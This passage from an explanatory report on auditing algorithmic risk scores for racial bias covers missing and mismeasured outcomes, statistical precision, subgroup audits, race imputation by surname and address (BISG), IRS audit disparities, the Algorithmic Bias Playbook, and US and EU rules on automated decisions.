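L / (L + F + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (L + α) / (L + F + α).

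The lower limit applies if the score flagged every patient with an unrecorded illness, and the upper limit applies if it flagged none of them.

Suppose that among 1,000 Black patients, 100 are recorded as ill, and the score flagged 40 of them and missed 60. The recorded false negative rate is 60%, compared with 55% among White patients, whose records are complete. If another 20 Black patients are ill but undiagnosed, the true rate for Black patients lies between 60/120 (50%), if the score flagged all 20, and 80/120 (67%), if it flagged none. The auditor can no longer be sure which group has the higher false negative rate. The rate is certain to be higher for Black patients only if at most nine of the 1,000 have an unrecorded illness.

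An auditor who knows something about the missing cases can narrow the range. Fogliato and colleagues show that the actual false negative rate is below the recorded one only if the score is more likely to flag people with an unrecorded outcome than people with a recorded one. This is implausible for a score that relies on diagnoses, because patients without a diagnosis tend to have low scores. In the example, the actual rate is therefore probably between 60% and 67%, which is worse for Black patients than the records suggest.

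Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, whose defenders had pointed out that it was calibrated by race, though only for rearrest. Police may be less likely to arrest a White person than a Black person for the same offense, and the evidence is strongest for drug crimes. White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, according to surveys, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if some White defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assumed the records for Black defendants were complete.

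Very few hidden offenders were enough to change the result. If they made up 4% of White defendants, COMPAS might fail the calibration test, depending on their scores. At about 7%, it would fail whatever their scores were. In a second version of the test, which compares the groups at each score from one to ten, 20 hidden offenders with a score of eight were enough to make COMPAS fail. In each case the score would be biased against Black defendants, because White defendants would be more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same score.

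A small amount of mismeasurement can also overturn a finding of bias. The researchers built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk. The apparent bias would disappear if 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

Assuming so little can make the ranges too wide to be useful. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for White defendants. With 5% hidden offenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With 12%, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is almost useless, to 0.84, which is very good. Surveys in which people report their own offenses could narrow such ranges by identifying offenders who weren't arrested, much as testing everyone's blood identifies sick people who weren't diagnosed.

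### Outcomes that are missing or that the decision changes

Sometimes the outcome is missing altogether. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes this among five ways a recorded outcome can differ from the one decision-makers care about. Outcomes are often missing because records show only what followed the decision somebody actually made, as with the police searches and loans discussed earlier.

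An auditor's choice of whom to include can also distort the measured outcome. Rode and Leida kept only people with Medicare coverage in all 12 months of 2017, which removes almost everyone who died that year. Everyone who remains has a full year of claims, so their counts of conditions are comparable. But if Black beneficiaries with high scores died more often than White beneficiaries with the same scores, the comparison left out some of the patients whose illness the scores had most underestimated. Reporting deaths at each score alongside the counts would have shown whether this happened.

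In other cases the records are correct, but the decision has changed the outcome, which is why the 2019 team checked for effects of the program. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrollment can raise a patient's costs while improving their health, so enrolled patients may look more expensive and healthier than they would have without the program.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients have the same score, and each would have one hospital stay next year without help. A program prevents half of the stays among the patients it enrolls, and it enrolls 40 of the White patients but only 10 of the Black patients. The White patients then have 80 stays and the Black patients have 95. An auditor would conclude that the score underestimates Black patients' needs, although the score ranked the two groups correctly and the unfairness was in who was enrolled.

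Leaving out the enrolled patients doesn't reliably solve this, because doctors may have enrolled the sickest people, and the remaining patients would then look healthier than their scores implied. It is better to vary the assumed effect of the program. If the program prevents no stays, the gap of 15 stays is an error in the score, but if it prevents half of the stays, the gap disappears. A trial of the program could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

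The choice of outcome also matters because a care program changes some outcomes faster than others. A count of chronic conditions changes little in the first year, since arranging appointments doesn't cure diabetes. Hospital stays can change quickly, and preventing them is often the program's whole purpose. An auditor who wants to use hospital stays would do best to calculate the scores and record the stays for a year before anyone acts on the scores.

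## Sample size, subgroups and missing race data

An audit can miss bias in a score, even when it measures the outcome well, if the audit includes too few patients or if errors for different kinds of patients cancel out. Many auditors also don't know the race of the people they study and have to estimate it.

### How precisely an audit can measure a gap

The gap of one chronic condition in the 2019 study came from one set of patients, and another set of similar patients would have given a slightly different number. The standard error describes how much an estimate typically varies for this reason. For the difference between two group averages, it is

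SE = σ × √(1/n_B + 1/n_W),

where n_B and n_W are the numbers of Black and White patients, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients differ from one another.

The top 3% of scores covered about 3,000 patient-years, about 530 of them from Black patients. If the standard deviation in this group is 2.8 conditions (an assumed figure), the gap between Black and White patients has a standard error of about 0.13, and a gap of 1.0 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.26. A health system with a tenth of the data would have about 53 Black and 247 White patient-years in its top 3%. Its standard error would be 0.42, and the interval for the same gap would run from 0.17 to 1.83.

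Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, Black patients. Doubling their number in the full sample would reduce the standard error from 0.134 to 0.103, while doubling the number of White patients would reduce it only to 0.128.

The calculation also treats every patient-year as independent, although the average patient appears in about two years. A second year from the same person adds little information if their health hardly changes. With m records per patient and a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If everyone in the top 3% appeared twice, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would rise from 0.13 to 0.18. Obermeyer and colleagues used clustered intervals, which account for this correlation.

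### Why "no significant difference" is not "no bias"

A gap is statistically significant at the usual level if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A small audit can easily miss a real bias by this test. If the true gap is 1.0 and the standard error is 0.42, about one audit in three would find no significant gap.

An equivalence test addresses this by reversing the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses the smallest gap that would matter, and then asks whether the data exclude gaps of that size or larger. A simple version checks whether the whole confidence interval lies inside the chosen limits. Here are some invented audits with a limit of 0.5 conditions and the same assumptions as before:

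| Amount of data | Estimated gap | 95% interval | Significant? | Rules out a gap of 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 2019 sample | 0.1 | −0.73 to 0.93 | No | No |
| The 2019 sample | 0.1 | −0.16 to 0.36 | No | Yes |
| Ten times the 2019 sample | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes | Yes |

The top two audits both found "no significant difference", but only the larger one gives any reassurance. In the bottom row, the gap is statistically significant but too small to matter by the auditor's own standard. That standard can't be derived from statistics because it depends on how the score is used. A gap of half a condition might be tolerable in a score that only prompts a doctor to look at a patient's record, but too large in one that fills the places automatically.

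### Finding the patients a score gets wrong

An average over everyone can also hide large errors for particular kinds of patients. But an auditor who tests many subgroups will find some apparent errors by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the score is perfect. Picking the worst-looking subgroup and then testing it on the same data makes the problem worse, because that subgroup looked worst partly by chance.

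Modenesi and colleagues designed their audit of the care-management score to avoid both problems. The 2019 team's synthetic data contain 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them from Black patients. The procedure was as follows:

1. Randomly assign 40% of the patient-years to fitting the models under audit, 30% to finding groups of similar patients, and 30% to testing those groups.
2. In the second portion, train a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, to predict the number of chronic conditions from 148 features of the previous year. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch.
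3. Link each patient to the most similar others and divide the resulting network into clusters. This produced five groups.
4. Assign the patients in the third portion to these groups, leaving out the 2% who don't clearly fit any of them.
5. In each group, compare the predicted number of conditions with the actual number, and compare the errors by race and by sex.

The researchers didn't use race or sex to form the groups. Patients in the same group have similar medical histories, at least in the ways that help predict illness. A forest can blur an error that follows a single strong predictor, so the researchers made a second set of groups with a simpler linear method.

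The researchers calculated *simultaneous* confidence intervals, which are meant to keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit to about 5%. Ordinary intervals carry that risk for every comparison. To set the width of the intervals, the researchers randomly reweighted the data 4,999 times to simulate what would happen if there were no errors to find. Each time, they recorded the largest estimate across all comparisons, measured in standard errors. They then made the real intervals wide enough to cover nearly all of these maximums.

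### Concentration and gaps within groups

The commercial score's average error in predicting illness was close to zero (interval −0.049 to 0.042), so an audit that checked only this average would have missed the errors in subgroups. The score understated illness only among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who account for a third of patient-years. It understated their illness by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups, it overstated illness by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions. The overstatement was largest for patients who had no routine laboratory tests but relatively high past costs. The score predicted 0.92 conditions for them, and they had 0.20.

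The error was even larger in one of the second set of groups, the 3% of patient-years with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions. The score predicted 4.3 conditions for these patients, but they had 7.7. Some error of this kind is likely in any score that captures illness imperfectly, because such a score pulls predictions for very sick and very healthy people towards the average.

The overall racial gap of 0.65 conditions had two sources. A larger share of Black patients' patient-years fell in the high-blood-pressure group (49%, against 33% for White patients), and there were also racial gaps within groups, such as 0.61 conditions in the high-blood-pressure group. By a rough calculation that treats the four healthier groups as one, the first source accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.65, so most of the gap was between Black and White patients with similar histories.

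The two parts need different remedies. If concentration were the whole problem, a developer could remove both the general error and the racial gap by raising the predictions for everyone in the high-blood-pressure group by 0.78, without using race. Because there is also a racial gap within that group, the same correction would leave Black patients' predictions about 0.5 conditions too low and White patients' about 0.1 too high. To fix that, the developer has to change what makes predictions differ between Black and White patients, which could mean using a different label, different inputs or a separate adjustment by race.

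The label made a large difference here too. Modenesi and colleagues trained two simple models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or the number of conditions. The overall racial gap was 0.47 conditions larger with the cost label (interval 0.35 to 0.58). With the health label, no group showed a detectable racial gap, and 98% of Black patient-years were in groups whose interval ruled out a gap of more than half a condition, which is much stronger evidence than a lack of significant results. A small gap of 0.13 conditions remained when the researchers pooled everyone.

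The cost label also produced a gap between women and men. Compared with actual illness, the cost model's predictions were 0.73 conditions higher for women than for men (interval 0.64 to 0.82), and the gap was detectable in all five groups. One would expect this if care cost more for women than for equally ill men, and it would put men at a disadvantage in a program meant for the sickest patients. An audit of the cost model that looked only at race would have missed this gap. The commercial score had only a small gap, 0.11 overall, and the model with the health label had none.

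### What the group-by-group audit can miss

Modenesi and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they had planted errors. In 15 of 17 scenarios, it located errors affecting one demographic group better than the best alternative way of grouping people. It did worse when an error affected only one end of a feature whose high and low values both raise risk. In a separate test of errors affecting everyone, a method that learns from the model's mistakes did better when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome.

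The method compares averages, so opposite errors within one group can cancel out. It also needs enough people in every group it compares. In an audit of intensive care data, the researchers could not compare Hispanic and White patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from about four hospitals. Patients in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, as repeated records of one person do. In simulations with 150 clusters of such related records, unequal in size, the audit of average errors gave a false alarm 9.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

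In the care-management example, the synthetic data don't link each patient's records across years, so the researchers had to treat the records as independent. The intervals also don't reflect the uncertainty in the original sample. The researchers note that no audit of this type can detect bias in the recorded outcome.

### Predicting race from a surname and an address

All these comparisons require the auditor to know each person's race. The hospital in the 2019 study had asked its patients, but many organizations have not. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that US credit card and auto loan companies can't require applicants to state their race, yet must show that they don't discriminate. Health plans can ask new members their race but can't obtain it for existing ones.

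The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. For someone with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The first term comes from national data on surnames, and the second is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White, and a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in a certain neighborhood. Someone with that surname and address then has a probability of being Black of (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%. Some versions also use first names.

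The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, show that this fails for the Asian category in census tables, which groups together people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin although their surnames differ and they tend to live in different places.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) assigned 1.85 million North Carolina voters their most probable race based on first name, surname and address, then compared the results with self-reported race. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% described themselves as Black. But the method correctly identified only 65% of the Black voters in the sample and labeled most of the others White. A method's accuracy figure can therefore be fairly high even when it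 misclassifies about a third of the group the auditor is concerned about.

### Why predicted race distorts the measured gap

If the labeling mistakes were random, they would make the groups look more alike, because some people in each group would be counted in the other and the two averages would move closer together. Xin and colleagues examined this using average car insurance premiums for each voter's zip code, age and sex. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. This mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71.

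The gap measured with predicted race was $3.42. Errors in predicted race were related to premiums because both the prediction method and insurers use addresses. White people in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labeled Black, and they are also charged those areas' premiums. The method likewise mislabels more Black people as White in mostly White areas. The measured gap therefore partly reflected differences between neighborhoods.

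An auditor can use the probabilities as weights instead of labeling each person as one race. A person with a 63% probability of being Black counts as 0.63 of a person in the Black average and 0.37 in the other. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using invented loan applicants in two neighborhoods. The richer one is 70% White and 30% Black, and the poorer one is the reverse. The auditor has to infer race from neighborhood alone. The table gives the gap between White and Black approval rates in percentage points. This report adds a third lending rule to the original two examples and calculates the weighted results for all three.

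| How the bank lends | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Also favors Black applicants by 10 points within each area | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Instead favors White applicants by 10 points within each area | 30 | 54 | 22 |

In the bottom two rows, approval rates range from 20% to 80%. Labels exaggerate the gap in every row because they treat each neighborhood as if only one group lived there. Weights give the right gap only in the top row, where race makes no difference to approval within a neighborhood. In the bottom row they understate the gap because they assign each group its neighborhood's average approval rate, which omits the 10-point difference between groups in the same neighborhood.

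In about 17 million US mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that labels overstated racial gaps in approval and weights understated them. The labels also depended on an arbitrary threshold. Requiring a probability above 50% left 6.5% of applicants without a label, while requiring 90% left out 63% and exaggerated the gap more. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta used labels with a 50% threshold to measure racial differences in who saw advertisements. The system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses the probabilities instead of converting them to labels.

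Weights are usually the better choice because their error has a simple form and often a predictable direction, but they can still understate a gap substantially. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an analysis of small-business loans in which weighting by race probabilities based on surname and address gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the probabilities came from images of the applicants.

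### Bounding the gap in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) predicts race from first names, surnames and addresses to estimate how much more often the IRS audits Black taxpayers than other taxpayers. The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited roughly 780,000.

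Let Y be 1 if the IRS audited a return, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and b be the predicted probability that B is 1. The true gap D is the Black audit rate minus the non-Black rate. The researchers estimated it in two ways. One used b as a weight, as in the loan example. The other fitted a straight line to audit rates at different values of b and read off the difference between b = 0 and b = 1. If the probabilities are accurate and the sample is large, the results are

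weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B),

straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The covariance in the top formula is positive if, among people with the same predicted probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. Weighting then assigns some of their audits to other taxpayers, which understates D. The covariance in the bottom formula is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher predicted probability more often, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. Fitting a straight line counts this difference as part of the racial gap, which overstates D. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

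To check the signs of the two covariances, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to voter files in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both were positive. Nationally, the weighted estimate of the gap in audit rates was 0.81 percentage points and the straight-line estimate was 1.34. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

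The gap between the bounds depends on how well names and addresses predict race. The weighted estimate is Cov(Y, b) / Var(B), and the straight-line estimate is Cov(Y, b) / Var(b). If the predictions were perfect, the two variances would be equal and the bounds would be identical. In the tax data, the lower bound is 60% of the upper bound.

Including more taxpayers would not have narrowed this range. The 95% interval for the weighted estimate was only 0.81 to 0.82, because sampling error is close to zero with 148 million returns. That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the race probabilities themselves. The method in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) includes it by also resampling the data used to estimate those probabilities, but Elzayn and colleagues found that this made their estimates only slightly less precise. Neither calculation accounts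 for the systematic error that produces the gap between 0.81 and 1.34.

The bounds depend on the signs of the covariances, which can differ between subgroups. Among people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for working people on low and middle incomes, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points. But the North Carolina data did not confirm the sign of the second covariance for this group, and the true gap there was slightly larger than the supposed upper bound. Among people who claimed the credit, both signs held and the gap was much larger, at 1.95 to 2.89 points.

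Race was not an input to the selection of these claimants, which was largely automated. The choice of what to predict is again part of the explanation. The IRS's main audit program for claimants uses a model designed to find credits that people shouldn't have received. The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate a model that targeted all unpaid tax instead. It selected Black claimants less often than others. The claimants who owed the most tended to have unreported business income and were disproportionately not Black. Auditing them would recover more money, but each audit would cost more.

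### Corrections and sensitivity checks

Bounds are useful only if they are narrow. Some researchers calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data, without assuming anything about the covariances. Elzayn and colleagues report that for tax audits these bounds were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

McCartan and colleagues get a single estimate from a stronger assumption, that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. Any difference in outcomes between surnames must then come from race. Suppose that in one neighborhood, people with one surname are 80% Black and 3.4% of the whole group is selected for a program, while people with another surname are 20% Black and 1.6% of that group is selected. A difference of 60 percentage points in the Black share goes with a difference of 1.8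 points in selection, so the racial gap is 1.8 / 0.6 = 3 points. If the two surnames were equally common, weighting would give only 1.1 points.

In a test on North Carolina voters, the new method estimated a gap of 48.5 percentage points between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats. The real gap was 54.6 points, and weighting gave an estimate of 24.1. The new method would fail if decision-makers reacted directly to names, as employers may when they read job applications. Broad racial categories can also undermine it, since two surnames in the same category may belong to communities with different incomes.

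Error rates need their own correction. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error in a weighted false negative rate depends on how wrong the race probabilities are among the ill patients a score missed and among those it found. An auditor can try a range of plausible errors for each group. Suppose a score misses half of all ill patients, 20% of ill patients are Black, and weighting gives a false negative rate of 50% for Black patients. If the average predicted probability of being Black is 2 points too low among the missed patients and 2 points too high among those the score found, the true rate is 55%. A small error in predicting race can therefore hide a larger gap in how well the score works.

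A health plan without race data could test a care-management score by weighting members by their predicted probability of being Black, but this would probably understate a gap like the one in the 2019 study. Among members with the same score and the same predicted probability, those who are Black are likely to be sicker, for the reasons that produced the original gap. The plan could treat the weighted estimate as a lower bound, but it would do better to check that assumption by asking some members their race.

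## How deployed scores are audited and what the rules require

The 2019 audit was possible because a hospital gave researchers access to its records. Most deployed scores get no outside test unless a regulator or a buyer insists on one. Regulators in New York insisted on one as soon as the audit came out.

### New York's demand to UnitedHealth

On October 25, 2019, two state officials wrote to David Wichmann, the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. Linda Lacewell headed the Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers, and Howard Zucker was the health commissioner. The researchers had not named the score, but the officials identified it as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. According to Government Technology, the officials told the company to investigate immediately, and to stop using Impact Pro or any similar program if it could not show that the program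 was free of racial bias.

This put the burden of proof on the company, and the officials did not need to show that anyone meant to discriminate. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their view that the "discriminatory results, whether intentional or not," were unlawful in New York. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) reports that they also objected to the use of past spending to triage patients, which was the source of the problem.

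It is less clear what would have satisfied them. Optum could have shown, correctly, that the score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The company publicly replied that the cost forecast was one of many pieces of information in the product and should not replace a doctor's judgment. The 2019 data give little support to that defense, because an enrollment process that included doctors' review corrected little or none of the bias.

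It is also unclear how the investigation ended. The developer had tested a new label with the researchers, but that work began before the letter. Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in 2024 that Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker had also written to executives at major insurers. He credited their letters with "a great impact" but said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

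### The Playbook's procedure

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* is the most complete attempt to turn the 2019 audit into a procedure that an organization can use to audit its own algorithms. Obermeyer and colleagues based it on work with dozens of insurers, health care providers, technology companies and regulators.

An audit starts with a list of every algorithm in use. The *Playbook* defines an algorithm broadly, as any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision. This includes simple point systems such as APACHE II, which estimates the risk of death from a severe illness. Few organizations have such a list, and staff may not think of a familiar score as an algorithm. The auditor therefore interviews people across departments and searches the medical records for variables whose names contain words like "score," "risk" or "index." A senior executive should keep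 the list up to date, with help from a committee that includes patients.

For each algorithm, the auditor then writes down the ideal target and the label (the *Playbook* calls the label the "actual target"). Finding the label can take some persistence. In the *Playbook*'s example, the head of a population health team describes a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers that it predicts risk. The auditor learns that it predicts cost only by reading the developer's promotional material. To find the ideal target, the auditor asks which decision the score informs. Comparing the two shows which algorithms to test first, as these examples from the *Playbook* illustrate:

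| Tool | Ideal target | Label | Why the two may differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and of the resources the patient will use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
| 6-Clicks mobility score, which informs where patients go after a hospital stay | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same limitation is harder to manage on a low income |
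| Models that predict new disease | The start of the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurer |

Next comes the test itself. The auditor checks whether the patients who supplied the training data resemble the local ones, and whether the score is calibrated on its own label. Passing these checks rules out some problems but not label choice bias. For that, the auditor draws a chart:

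1. Put the score on the horizontal axis, in percentiles or tenths.
2. Put a measure of the ideal target on the vertical axis, and plot its average at each score separately for each group, with 95% confidence intervals.
3. If the picture is unclear, run a statistical test at the threshold where the decision changes.
4. Redraw the chart with other measures of the ideal target, such as laboratory results.

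If the lines for two groups separate, people with the same score have different needs. For the third step, the *Playbook* suggests comparing average need among everyone above the threshold, such as patients with scores in the top 2%. Because of inframarginality, it is safer to compare only patients close to the threshold, if there are enough of them.

Auditors sometimes care more about missed illnesses than about calibration. At one large academic medical center, a team examined the Emergency Severity Index, which helps decide who gets a quick first assessment. This assessment uses few resources, so giving one to a healthy patient does little harm, but missing a critical illness can be disastrous. In a care-management program, by contrast, a wrongly chosen patient takes a place from someone else. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team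 translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the medical records. The index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

That finding about who gets missed is serious, but the cancer screening examples showed that even an accurate score can miss more cases in one group than in another. The chart would help show whether the index is also miscalibrated.

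### Repairing or withdrawing a score

When the chart shows a gap, the *Playbook*'s preferred remedy is to retrain the model on the measure used to find it. The auditor then redraws the chart with the new scores. An organization that could measure the gap already has some of the data it needs for retraining.

Sometimes the better label exists only for some patients. One of the team's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to people with diabetes whose blood sugar was high. A common approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high result on the HbA1c blood sugar test, which treats untested patients as if their blood sugar were low. The model then learns to give low predictions to people who rarely see a doctor. The partner instead trained its model only on patients with a test result, applied it to everyone, and planned to send kits for home testing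 to the untested patients with the highest predictions. In early results, these were disproportionately patients of color and people from poorer neighborhoods.

The method needs the kits because untested patients may differ from tested ones with similar records, and without new measurements nobody would know whether the predictions were right.

If neither retraining nor new data reduces the bias enough, the organization should suspend the algorithm or stop using it. A hospital that buys its scores from a vendor may have to do this quickly, since it often can't retrain the product. To prevent a recurrence, the *Playbook* recommends a written record of each algorithm's targets and its performance by group, a safe way for staff to report concerns, and repeated audits. A score that passes one audit can fail a later one if the hospital changes its equipment or begins to serve different patients.

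Label choice bias was the most common problem Obermeyer and colleagues found, but their evidence comes from organizations that chose to work with them, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in general. In a program with a fixed number of places, switching to a better label shifts places from some patients to others, so they overstate the benefit when they report that retrained algorithms were both fairer and better "for everyone."

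### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor can learn something from very little data, but each further question requires more access.

| The auditor has | The auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Scores and race | Whether the system selects groups at different rates |
| Also the label, such as next year's costs | Whether the score predicts its label equally well for each group |
| Also health outcomes from a separate source | Whether people with the same score are equally ill |
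| Also the model's inputs | Whether a different label would reduce the gap |

The scores should be the original numbers, not broad categories, and should date from before the outcomes. The auditor also needs to know the threshold and who received the program, since the program may have changed the outcomes. Where an organization hasn't recorded race, the *Playbook* suggests predicting it from surnames and addresses, which introduces the distortions already described.

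The table's first three rows don't require access to the model. In the Senate testimony, Obermeyer argued that this makes audits practical, because companies can keep their trade secrets and regulators needn't work out all the ways a complex model could go wrong. Regulators need to know what the model is meant to predict and whether it predicts that accurately for each group in independent data. Obermeyer compared this to drug regulation, in which a company names the outcome its drug should improve and then tests the effect in a trial.

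The argument is right about detecting a gap, but explaining one usually takes more information. The 2019 team needed the inputs to show that the label was responsible. Honest labeling of the product also matters, because a developer could pass the test with a score that accurately predicts cost. That is harmless only if buyers know the score predicts cost.

Independent data are hard to obtain. Dandelion Health, which Obermeyer co-founded, offers developers a free evaluation on its own national dataset, with results by race, age, income and region. Such a service could catch many problems, although Obermeyer's role in the company gives him an interest in recommending evaluations. The results may also not hold at a particular hospital. Black patients cost much less than equally ill White patients at the hospital in the 2019 study but not in Milliman's Medicare sample, so the same cost model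 could pass an evaluation in one place and fail in the other.

### Which test each rule implies

Several laws now require organizations to check automated decisions for bias. The comparisons they require differ, and none of the laws clearly requires the one that revealed the bias in the 2019 score.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must examine | Would it reveal a gap like the one in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
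| US Section 1557 rule (2024) | Health programs with federal funding | Tools with protected attributes among their inputs | Only if the organization chooses to compare health at the same score |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Impact ratios | No |
| New York State insurance letter (2024) | Insurers setting prices and deciding whom to cover | Disproportionate effects and less biased alternatives | It depends on which people count as alike |
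| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Possible biases in the data | Only if the developer questions the label as well as the sample |

### Federal health rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools." According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term covers both software and paper flowcharts. It includes tools that help determine who is eligible for certain care, so it would seem to cover a care-management score.

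Organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Impact Pro did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital searching for such inputs would have identified it. The hospital could miss a similar score that left out age and sex, even if the score's predictions reflected racial differences in past spending, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule also does not require a particular test, so a hospital could examine a cost score, find it well calibrated on cost, and believe it had complied.

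In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The section on decision support tools is not among the affected sections listed in HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), and HHS confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force.

Federal rules against discriminatory effects have narrowed considerably. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programs, and federal regulations had long extended that ban to policies with a discriminatory effect, even without a discriminatory purpose. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it was doing the same, arguing that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organizations to make decisions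 by race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

The removal of disparate-impact provisions from HHS's Title VI regulations matters a great deal for a score like Impact Pro. The developer left race out and chose the industry's standard label, so a calibration gap alone would be weak evidence of intent. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain how far the surviving rule on decision tools covers unintended unequal treatment. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* adds that patients can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals have no right to do so. Such claims are still available under other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act.

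HHS also removed a provision that had allowed organizations to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. This probably makes it riskier to correct a biased score by setting a lower threshold for Black patients. Replacing the label is safer on this point, since predicting illness instead of cost doesn't require using race.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Before an employer uses an automated tool to screen applicants or employees, an auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer then publishes a summary.

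If the tool gives scores instead of making a selection, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for a job, and half of each group score above the median. The employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 18 of them White and 2 Black. The published impact ratio is 50/50, or 1, but the ratio of interview rates is 2/18, or 0.11.

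The law sets no minimum ratio, and the calculation uses no measure of job performance. Like the four-fifths rule, such a calculation would have missed the bias in the care-management score. Its advantage is that the figures are simple to produce and applicants can see them.

### State insurance rules and the EU AI Act

In July 2024, five years after the letter to UnitedHealth, the same New York department issued a circular letter telling insurers more precisely what it expected. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that insurers using AI or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing must first assess whether the system discriminates unfairly between people in similar situations. If the system disproportionately affects a demographic group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's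 *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. Insurers are also responsible for tools they buy from others.

The most useful part of the department's letter is the search for an alternative. The 2019 team did this kind of search when it retrained three models. But the department didn't specify whether patients are in similar situations when they have the same illnesses or when they have the same expected costs, and only the first reading reveals the bias in a cost label. The letter is also limited to the price and availability of insurance, so it doesn't apply to a score that selects members for extra care.

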